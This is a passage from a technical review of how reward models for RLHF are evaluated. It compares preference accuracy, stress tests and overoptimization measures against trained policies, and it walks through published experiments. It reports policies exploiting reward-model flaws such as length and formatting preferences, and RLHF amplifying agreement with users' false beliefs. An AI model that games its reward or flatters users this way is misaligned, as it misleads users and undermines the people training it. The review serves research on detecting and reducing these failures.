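If the scores are correct, the average is 0. The best response gets a push of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as much. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response, and the best one becomes rarer. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best response now gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre one −0.05, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. But when the two responses are similar, learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one.

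They saw the same kind of stalling in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. It already satisfied one much more often than the other. When it got half credit for each constraint, it could learn only the easier one. When it got credit only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

A tester can't fully sort real errors into these classes without knowing the gold reward. But it is possible to check whether a wrongly ranked response scores below the policy's average. Harm-aware accuracy forgives such errors. For pairs, it is the share in which

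r(x, y_r) < max( r(x, y_c), average score of the policy's own responses to x )

Shang and colleagues estimated the average from ten responses per prompt. In the invented example below, that average is 2.0 for all four prompts.

| Chosen | Rejected | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | Right | Right |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | Right | Right |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | Wrong | Right |
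| 2.4 | 3.1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| | | 50% | 75% |

In the third pair, the reward model prefers the wrong response, but both responses score below the policy's average, so training should discourage both. In the fourth, training would reinforce the worse response more strongly than the better one. The measure would not penalize the third error even if the chosen response were the best answer available, although the policy would then learn to avoid that response.

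Harm-aware accuracy raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.29 for the larger Llama policy and from −0.11 to about 0.40 for the smaller one. It made almost no difference for OLMo (−0.19) and none for Qwen3-1.7B-Base (0.34). The Qwen model had no instruction training, so its own responses probably scored too low for the measure to discount many errors.

It had mixed results as a way to choose a reward model. It picked the best one for both Llama policies, while the models picked by plain accuracy fell 26% and 18% short of the largest available gain. For OLMo, its pick fell 22% short, compared with 16% for plain accuracy. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help.

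### A strong predictor for best-of-N but not for PPO

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured outcomes by performance on ordinary benchmarks for language models instead of by a gold reward model. Its own benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those.

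In the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each question in seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per question. Across the reward models, the average benchmark result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This is strong evidence, but two choices favoured a high correlation. Malik and colleagues included reward models that ranged from very poor to excellent, and they deliberately used a policy of modest ability. Stronger policies got more of their 16 responses right, which left a reward model less to choose between.

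For PPO, they started from the same policy and used 17 reward models. The policy's average on nine benchmarks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-N | Result after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine good ones from the Tulu lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the Tulu lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
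| Two from the Tulu lineage with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the RewardBench 2 score has a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with best-of-N performance and −0.04 with performance after PPO. Accuracy did identify the deliberately poor reward models. Among the nine good ones, however, RewardBench 2 scores spanned 19 points while results after PPO spanned only 1.2, and the model with the second-lowest score produced the best result.

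The three reward models built on Llama had the highest scores and the best results under best-of-N, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations (described below) also ranked these three at or near the top, so a developer would not have foreseen the problem from those benchmarks. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

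That advice rests on only three mismatched reward models, all built on the same language model, and Shang and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Their Qwen policy gained the most from a reward model built on Llama, which did slightly better than four built on Qwen. Sharing a lineage may matter only in some training setups.

### Human votes as the outcome

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations and had people judge the trained policies. According to Malik and colleagues, the benchmark combines human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models, with right and wrong answers to questions from five existing benchmarks.

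Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train policies with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on ranked pairs of responses. They then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. Of the measures they compared, plain accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the votes best, ahead of measures based on right and wrong answers.

Human votes avoid the main weakness of a gold reward model, which is that it may make the same errors as the models under test. But with only nine reward models and many possible predictors, the best predictor can look good by chance. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also gives a policy less opportunity to find new responses that the reward model overrates, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

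Ma and colleagues tried a similar check for personal preferences with six reward models. A language model judged whether the policies' responses met each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on their benchmark and this outcome was 0.26 under best-of-N and 0.37 under PPO. Correlations of that size are common by chance with only six reward models, though they call accuracy on the benchmark a faithful predictor. They report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on about a thousand pairs per subject, but these don't measure how well accuracy would predict the outcome for another reward model.

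### Why the results differ

| Study | Reward models | Optimization | Measure of outcome | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, differing in label noise | Best-of-N; PPO | Another of the ten | 0.75; 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 public ones | RLOO | ArmoRM | −0.21 to 0.34 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113; 17 | Best-of-N; PPO | Benchmarks | 0.87 (Pearson); −0.04 |
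| Ma and colleagues | 6 public ones | Best-of-N; PPO | Language model judge | 0.26; 0.37 |

The choice of reward models accounts for part of the difference. Flipping more labels makes a reward model worse in a single way, which accuracy detects well, but public reward models can reach the same accuracy with different weaknesses. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy predicted the best-of-N outcome much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. The range of quality also matters, because accuracy easily separates a broken reward model from a good one, but developers usually have to choose between several good ones.

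The optimization method matters because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, as accuracy does. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01. Both have the same accuracy and pick the same winner. But in reinforcement learning, the second gives a training signal only a hundredth as strong. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* According to Shang and colleagues' summary, a reward model provides little training signal when its scores for the policy's responses have low variance, however accurate their order.

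Reward variance is therefore a candidate predictor in its own right. Because it depends on the policy's responses, it could help explain why the same reward model works for one policy and not another. But variance alone can't identify a good reward model, since one that strongly prefers bad responses also has high variance. Rescaling the scores removes some of the differences between reward models, and Shang and colleagues did this for every batch of training data. However, their batches mixed several prompts, so a reward model whose scores vary mostly between prompts would still give only a weak training signal for distinguishing responses to the same prompt.

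Best-of-16 also moves only about 1.8 nats from the starting policy, by the KL formula given earlier. Reinforcement learning can move much further, to responses unlike those in any accuracy test.

How well accuracy predicts also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the table for the four small policies, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts in every case. Wen and colleagues found that even paraphrasing the test prompts weakened the correlation under PPO, and that paraphrasing more of them weakened it further. Paraphrasing made less difference under best-of-N.

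The choice of gold reward can greatly change the result. Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward instead of ArmoRM, and tested ArmoRM as one of the 13 reward models. The correlation between plain accuracy and the gain rose from −0.11 to 0.76. The policy's five largest gains came from the five reward models in the same Skywork series as the new gold reward. Reward models from one series probably share preferences, including mistaken ones, which would raise both their measured accuracy and the measured gain.

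For the larger Llama policy, Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare responses from before and after training. The GPT model preferred the trained policy's response 64.6% of the time when training used the most accurate of the 13 reward models, as measured by ArmoRM's labels, and 76.9% when it used the least accurate.

Plain preference accuracy is therefore a strong baseline for a stress test to beat when the reward models vary widely in quality and are used for best-of-N sampling. It is a weak baseline when a developer is choosing between several good reward models for reinforcement learning, so a stress test that correlates even modestly with downstream performance would be an improvement.

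These outcomes also don't quite measure exploitability, because a policy can end with a low gold reward either by exploiting the reward model or by hardly learning anything. After PPO with the three Llama-based reward models, results were only slightly above the starting 54.1, which fits either explanation. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a decline later in training. To measure exploitability, researchers need to record both the reward model's own score and the gold reward throughout training.

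## Stress-test scores and accuracy compared across reward models

Few researchers have measured both stress-test scores and plain accuracy on the same reward models and then compared both with the results after optimization. The two main comparisons use RM-Bench or a copy of it, so the evidence is mostly about length and formatting.

### RM-Bench against RewardBench

Liu and colleagues used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset. Each had a matching policy, trained by PPO with the same settings. They compared the reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench's maths, code and safety pairs with the policies' results on ordinary benchmarks in those domains. The Pearson correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

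Both p-values are consistent with a sample of twelve points, one for each reward model in each domain. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The intervals mostly overlap, and both include zero. They are probably too narrow, because the twelve points come from only four reward models and so are not independent.

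Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code. They argued that language models nearly always write code answers in the same Markdown style. This is plausible, but the choice of measure matters a lot for these four models.

| Training data | Maths: Easy | Maths: Normal | Maths: Hard | Code: Normal | Code: Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 70.6 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 50.7 | 43.9 |
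| StackExchange | 85.8 | 51.2 | 15.9 | 53.7 | 21.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 88.1 | 50.9 | 13.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 |
| Nectar | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 55.4 |

In code, the Nectar model has the lowest Normal accuracy and the highest Hard accuracy. The Normal scores are all close to chance, and with 228 code pairs each has a standard error of about 3 points, so their order is mostly noise. In maths, the Nectar model has by far the best Hard accuracy but does slightly worse than chance when the styles match. Its high Hard accuracy comes from a preference for short, plain answers. The 0.55 therefore partly measures the direction of each model's style preference rather than its ability to recognize a correct answer.

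The same paper also reports policy scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of open-ended requests that can adjust scores for length and Markdown. Policies did better under this adjustment when their reward model had higher Hard accuracy on chat. Liu and colleagues found a similar trend for length alone on AlpacaEval. These narrower results fit the purpose of a style test better, since it makes sense for such a test to predict style bias in the policy. But the trend depends heavily on the HH-RLHF reward model, which scored 53% on chat Hard, while the other three scored between 13% and 20%.

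### Measuring overoptimization in mathematics

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics, where correctness provides an undisputed gold reward. Nine of the models score a whole response, and five are process reward models. The policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a maths specialist, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

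For each problem in MATH500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, they sampled 1,024 responses and had each reward model pick the one it scored highest. They recorded how often the pick was correct as the number of candidates grew, and fitted the best-of-N parabola from Gao and colleagues to the results. They then defined the degree of overoptimization:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

x is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and k is the largest value of x, about 2.4 for 1,024 responses. The curve f is the gain in gold reward when responses are selected by gold reward, and g is the gain in gold reward when they are selected by the reward model's score. If g stays between zero and f, γ is the share of the available gain lost by selecting with the reward model.

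Suppose picking by correctness raises accuracy by f(x) = x(30 − 4x) percentage points. The area under this curve up to x = 2.4 is 68. The table compares three invented reward models against it.

| Reward model | g(x) | Highest gain | Gain at the end | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly good | x(15 − 4x) | 14.1 | 13.0 | 0.64 |
| Scores at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Helps at first, then collapses | x(16 − 10x) | 6.4 | −19.2 | 1.00 |

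For the fairly good model, the area between the curves is 43.2, so γ = 43.2 / 68 = 0.64. The other two models get the same γ, one because its random scores give optimization nothing to exploit, and the other because its scores lead the selection to answers much worse than the starting ones. So γ is a good measure of how useful a reward model is for selection, but it doesn't distinguish a model that can be exploited from one that is merely weak.

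With MetaMATH-Mistral and correctness as the gold reward, γ ranged from 0.42 for a process reward model from Skywork to 0.99 for a small OpenAssistant model. γ correlated strongly with PPO results, with an r² above 0.7. The r² is the square of the Pearson correlation, and measures the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. γ also correlated strongly with best-of-64 results, but that is less informative because γ itself comes from best-of-N runs.

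Kim and colleagues also computed γ with the Skywork process reward model as the gold reward. For Llama-3, this is hardly a second check, because for 12 of the 13 other reward models the new value is 0.567 times the value based on correctness.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it.

### Sixteen tests of the same reward models

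The 16 tests are built from MATH500 problems and differ in where the correct and wrong answers come from, how many there are, and how strict the scoring is. The table shows five of them, with correctness as the gold reward. In each cell, the first number is for MetaMATH-Mistral and the second is for Llama-3. The last column is computed from the paper's results for individual reward models, ten for MetaMATH-Mistral and nine for Llama-3.

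| Correct answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ | r² with result after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.25 |
| One in three styles | One in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.49 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from varied models | 0.82, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.62 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models; every correct one must beat every wrong one | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.79 |
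| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models; average over the nine pairs | 0.89, 0.71 | 0.83, 0.82 |

The RM-Bench-style test predicts γ much better than the RewardBench-style pairs do. But for both policies and both outcomes, it predicts less well than plain accuracy on single pairs whose wrong answers come from varied models. This second gap is uncertain because there are only 14 reward models. For MetaMATH-Mistral, the 95% interval for r² with γ is 0.03 to 0.76 for the RM-Bench-style test and 0.52 to 0.94 for the single varied pairs. The test with three correct and three wrong answers is more clearly better than the RM-Bench-style test, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.98.

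The RewardBench-style pairs fail because the two sides are easy to tell apart. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's step-by-step rewrites average 407. The OpenAssistant model and internlm2-20b-reward both scored 95.1% on the original pairs. When GPT-4o rewrote only the correct solutions, internlm2-20b-reward still scored 84.2%, but the OpenAssistant model fell to 20.2%. Its original score had depended on some feature of the human solutions other than correctness, which Kim and colleagues identify as length.

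The r² with γ also depends on which models wrote the wrong answers. With GPT-4o's rewritten solutions as the correct answers, r² for MetaMATH-Mistral was 0.50 when all the wrong answers came from Gemma 2 27B and 0.75 when they all came from Mixtral. It was 0.82 when they came from a random mixture of models, and a second random draw gave the same value.

RewardMATH, a benchmark that sets one correct solution against nine wrong ones, uses a similar idea. *AceMath* (2024), which introduces a family of maths models, reports that many reward models with more than 95% on RewardBench's maths pairs got only 20% to 37% on RewardMATH. Part of that fall comes from the stricter format, because the correct solution has to beat all nine wrong ones and random scores would succeed only 10% of the time. Results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough split for one reward model, ArmoRM, which got 98.7% on the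 RewardBench-style pairs, 67.5% on single pairs with rewritten solutions and varied wrong answers, and 20.5% against nine wrong answers at once. Better matched pairs therefore account for about 31 points of its fall, and the stricter format for the other 47.

The stricter format, with nine wrong answers, is still informative. Skywork's process reward model scored only 79.9% on the RewardBench-style pairs, well behind ArmoRM, but it scored 55.1% against nine wrong answers and had a far lower γ than ArmoRM (0.42 versus 0.78). Across all 14 reward models, accuracy against nine wrong answers correlated with γ, with an r² of 0.94 for MetaMATH-Mistral and 0.80 for Llama-3.

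### How much the style changes contribute

The RM-Bench-style test differs from the better tests in that it deliberately varies style and takes all its answers from GPT-4o. A few other tests help separate these two factors. The figures are again r² with γ for MetaMATH-Mistral.

| Test (average over pairs) | r² |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's answers, both in the same style | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o's answers, all nine combinations of style | 0.41 |
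| Correct answer in three styles, wrong answers from varied models | 0.68 |
| Correct and wrong answers both from varied models | 0.89 |

Adding the comparisons across styles raised r² by 0.07. This is the study's closest measure of what the stress test adds to plain accuracy on the same answers, but the gain is small enough to be due to chance or to averaging nine comparisons instead of three. Replacing the wrong answers with ones from varied models raised r² by another 0.27. Those wrong answers were nearly five times as diverse as three styles of the same answer, by a measure based on a text-encoding model. The diversity probably helps because a reward model in use has to score many different mistakes, and a test with one mistake in three styles covers only one.

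Style robustness may still matter, though. The RM-Bench-style score averages all nine combinations, so much of any style preference cancels out. Kim and colleagues don't report an r² for Hard accuracy or for the gap between Easy and Hard, which would test this more directly. Their copy of the benchmark also has a weaker contrast than intended, because the concise wrong answers were almost as long as the detailed ones.

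Four reward models appear in both papers, and comparing their results gives a crude idea of how Hard accuracy might have performed. The accuracies below are from RM-Bench's maths pairs.

| Reward model | Normal | Hard | γ, MetaMATH-Mistral | γ, Llama-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 71.6 | 67.0 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | 68.2 | 67.4 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 65.1 | 49.4 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
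| Eurus-RM-7b | 62.6 | 38.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

For MetaMATH-Mistral, Normal accuracy puts the four reward models in the right order, and Hard accuracy reverses only the top two, which are less than half a point apart. Hard accuracy spreads the models out much more, but it doesn't improve on Normal accuracy's ordering. Four models are too few to settle the matter.

### The closest match to γ is not the best guide to PPO

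Of the two tests with three correct and three wrong answers, the stricter one, which fails a reward model for a single misplaced wrong answer, predicted γ better, while the average over pairs predicted PPO results better. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how each method uses the scores. Best-of-N needs the top-scoring response to be correct, so the stricter test fits it well. PPO learns from many responses at once, so partly correct rankings still help. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and recommend using γ to check a test, not as the goal of its design.

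That advice seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. After PPO, accuracy on MATH500 ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% for MetaMATH-Mistral and from 25.2% to 29.4% for Llama-3, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Ten reward models are also too few to reliably distinguish an r² of 0.74 from one of 0.83. The explanation does fit the contrast between best-of-N and PPO that Malik and colleagues found.

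The PPO results here are more predictable than that contrast suggests. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues tested the reward models and the trained policies on the same 500 problems and judged both by correctness. Their reward models, like those of Wen and colleagues, also differed greatly in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

Outside maths, Kim and colleagues report only best-of-16 results, using nine reward models and Llama-3 as the policy. In code, their test with three varied answers on each side correlated better with those results than RewardBench or RM-Bench. In safety, RM-Bench had a strongly negative correlation, meaning that reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to pick worse responses. Their own test had a Spearman correlation just above 0.6, below the roughly 0.7 needed for statistical significance with nine models. GPT-4o-mini judged the safety outcomes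 on 200 prompts, and Kim and colleagues consider those judgements unstable. RM-Bench's negative correlation may also result from that instability.

### A perturbation score set against trained policies

Zang and colleagues compared the results of their audit, which covers ten kinds of rewrite and goes beyond style, with policies after PPO. They chose five reward models with low risk scores on the RM-Bench chat pairs and five with high scores. They used each reward model to train two copies of the same Llama-3-8B policy, one normally and the other on prompts with added noise, such as typing errors and random links, and instructions to write in altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two copies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to ignore style, format and language.

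The more a reward model's confidence dropped in the audit, the more often the policy from the noisy training lost to its counterpart. The Spearman correlation was −0.881, the strongest for any perturbation score compared against trained policies. Much of that strength comes from how the models were selected. If the audit only separated the five good models from the five bad ones and ordered each group randomly, the correlation would still average −0.76.

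The outcome also doesn't directly measure exploitability. Each policy competed only against its twin, so a reward model that ruined both copies equally would look robust. The experiment supports the more modest claim that reward models that are sensitive to rewrites in an audit also produce worse policies when similar rewrites occur in training. That is useful to a developer whose training prompts are noisy. The case study has no corresponding correlation for preference accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the audit was the better predictor. It also combines all ten rewrites into one risk score.

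### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so those reasons can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a kind response over a clinical one, but its stated reason is the bulleted list. This counts as a success when measuring preference accuracy, even though a policy trained with this reward model could learn to write more lists.

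To find such cases, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model's reasons agreed with it. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs in which the verdict and reasons are both right. The method is meant to detect the same fault as a perturbation test, but without editing the responses.

Lai and colleagues' first experiment comes close to the ideal comparison of reward models with equal accuracy. The accuracies of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. On one of these, HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave unsound reasons for 40% of its correct verdicts and RRM-32B for 59%, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two. Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving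 on ordinary benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The check on reasons predicted this difference and accuracy did not. However, this is a comparison of only one pair of models, and they differ in many other ways.

Over a wider set that added the paper's own reward models, the Pearson correlation with the policies' average benchmark result was 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the benchmark. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B. The policy averages that the paper lists for the other six reward models give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still has the stronger correlation on every benchmark, but six models are too few to be confident about differences of that size. Two of the six had also been trained to give reasons that match the reference explanations, and that training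 may explain both their high fidelity scores and their better policies.

None of these studies measures how a paraphrase score or a sycophancy score alone correlates with the behaviour of trained policies. A link between either score and exploitation is still an assumption based on how training works.

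## Training policies against reward models with known weaknesses

Public reward models differ in so many ways that a correlation across them can't show which difference mattered. A more direct approach is to change one weakness in a reward model, or measure it closely, and then optimize a policy against that model. These experiments use few reward models, often just two, but they cover paraphrases and agreement with the user.

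### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues tried to train a reward model that would withstand the rewrites in reWordBench. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations, in which each response y has a numerical rating s. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each response into a new version ỹ, and then minimized the average of this loss:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

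The first term of the loss penalizes the gap between the original response's score and its rating. The second penalizes any difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's, weighted by α, which is set to 10. Suppose the rating is 3, the original scores 3.2 and the paraphrase scores 2.6. The first term is then 0.04 and the second is 3.6, so nearly all the loss comes from the inconsistency. If both versions scored 2.6, the loss would be only 0.16, even though the original's score would be further from its rating.

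The paraphrases also double the number of responses in the reward model's training data. To separate this effect from that of the penalty, Wu and colleagues trained another model with each paraphrase as an extra example, given the same rating as the original. The table shows each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs, then on the rewritten ones.

| Training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Maths and code |
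| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.6 → 78.3 | 70.6 → 54.1 | 84.6 → 75.3 | 86.6 → 65.9 |
| Paraphrases as extra data | 93.0 → 80.8 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 85.2 → 67.0 |
| Paraphrase penalty | 90.5 → 82.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

In chat, the penalty cut the accuracy drop from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from higher accuracy on the rewritten pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In safety, the drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the rewritten ones. A smaller drop can therefore occur even when the model has become less accurate on both sets.

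The penalty reduced the drop under paraphrasing from 5.0 points to 1.4 in chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in safety, but the drop hardly changed in harder chat (6.6 to 6.4) and grew from 4.9 to 5.5 in maths and code. The average drop under the other rewrites fell in all four categories, for example from 17.1 to 8.9 in harder chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 in maths and code. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness to paraphrases generalizes. Perhaps the penalty instead made the scores less responsive to surface features of any kind.

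They then used the standard and penalized reward models to improve the same policy, both by best-of-64 sampling and by fine-tuning the policy on its own best-of-64 picks. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, responses obtained with the penalized model won in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. Selecting the reward model by its accuracy drop would therefore have led to better responses than selecting it by preference accuracy, since the standard model was more accurate on the original pairs in all four categories.

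This is the clearest case in which robustness and accuracy rank reward models differently and robustness is the better guide. But it involves only one pair of reward models, so robustness had a 50% chance of picking the better one by luck. The judge was also the language model that wrote the paraphrases, so the penalized model may have learned some of the judge's preferences in training. Wu and colleagues did find that controlling for length made no real difference.

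The experiment also doesn't measure exploitability. Best-of-64 moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and the policies improved with the penalized model beat the starting one 60% to 80% of the time, so optimization had not gone far enough for the quality of that model's picks to collapse. The result is evidence that the penalized model selects better responses under moderate optimization, but it doesn't show whether that model would hold up longer under reinforcement learning.

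### Contrasting prompts and deliberately worsened answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, ran an earlier experiment with a sensitivity probe that changes the prompt. They paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as one that asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and one that asks for those in additive models. They measured two kinds of consistency:

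response consistency = share of cases with r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)

instruction consistency = share of cases with r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)

Here y_A is the right answer to prompt x_A, and y_B is the right answer to x_B. Reward models with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.6% on the first measure and 49.4% on the second, while people scored about 82% on both. The second result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because it depends on score differences between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary.

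Fine-tuning on examples in the same format raised response consistency to 64.2% and instruction consistency to 62.9%, but preference accuracy rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. On Stack Exchange questions, one of their four datasets, Shen and colleagues then used PPO to train one policy against an ordinary reward model and another against a fine-tuned one. Human raters gave the second policy 57.8% for usefulness and the first 50.9%. The policies hardly differed in factual accuracy (50.0% and 49.1%) or relevance. The gain in usefulness thus came with a large gain in consistency and a very small one in preference accuracy. Because consistency and preference accuracy both favoured the fine-tuned reward model, the experiment can't show which measure a developer should trust when they conflict.

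Srivastava and colleagues combine both kinds of probe in a training method called Crome. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The better version becomes the preferred response in a new training pair. To teach invariance, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie, which pushes the predicted preference towards 50%. Neither answer addresses the new question, so neither deserves a higher score, and the reward model learns to ignore any remaining differences in length or style. Developers don't need to know which irrelevant features the model relies on to use this method.

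Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in maths and code. It also improved accuracy on reWordBench and best-of-N results on chat, safety and maths prompts. Wu and colleagues' penalty made a reward model more robust but less accurate on unchanged pairs, so their result could indicate which measure better predicts the outcome. Crome improved both measures, which is better for developers but provides weaker evidence on that question.

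In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a reward model to help find responses that it scored wrongly, then fine-tuned it on them. Its robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, but the quality of policies trained with the fine-tuned model by PPO or DPO, or optimized by best-of-N, stayed about the same. A large gain on a stress test may therefore bring no visible gain in policy quality, although the policies did rely less on irrelevant features.

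### The reward gap between agreeing and correcting

When a user states something false, a policy can agree or correct the mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how optimization changes the balance. If the starting policy agrees with probability p, then for a fully optimized policy

change in agreement = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over responses that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z(x) is the average over all responses. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If agreeing responses all score one point higher and β = 1, a policy that agrees 20% of the time ends up at 40%. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.7%, because training has so little agreement to reinforce.

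Under weak optimization, whether training makes the policy agree with users more or less often depends only on the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose half of the policy's responses correct the user and all score 1. Of the half that agree, 5% score 3 and the rest score 0, so the reward gap is −0.85. With β = 1, agreement falls from 50% to 42%, as a tester would expect from the gap, but with β = 0.5, which means stronger optimization, it rises to 74%.

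To measure the gap in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from a user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The proportion was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

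They next tested whether the gap predicts what happens under optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N with an ordinary instruction-tuned policy. As predicted, when N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one.

This is good evidence that a fixed audit set can predict which way a specific behaviour will drift. The result is partly guaranteed, though, because the reward model that produced the gap also picked the responses. The gap could still have failed to transfer from one set of responses to another. It was measured on responses that a different language model wrote when instructed to agree or disagree, and its sign still held for what the policy wrote by itself.

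The test also predicts drift within one reward model, so it doesn't establish that a reward model with more positive gaps would produce a more sycophantic policy than other reward models would. It doesn't show an advantage over preference accuracy either. The gap is nearly a preference accuracy for one carefully chosen kind of pair, except that it also uses the size of the score difference.

Counting the prompts on which correcting responses score higher isn't enough to forecast whether optimization will reduce sycophancy overall. Correcting responses scored higher on 60% to 70% of prompts, but a PPO-trained version of the policy agreed with users' mistakes more often than the original did across the full set. The overall effect depends on the size of the reward gaps and how often the policy already agrees, and Shapira and colleagues did not test a forecast that combines them.

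Their analysis does give the smallest correction that would stop agreement from rising. Whenever a response agrees with a false belief, the developer subtracts

penalty = max( 0, β · ln( m₁ / m₀ ) )

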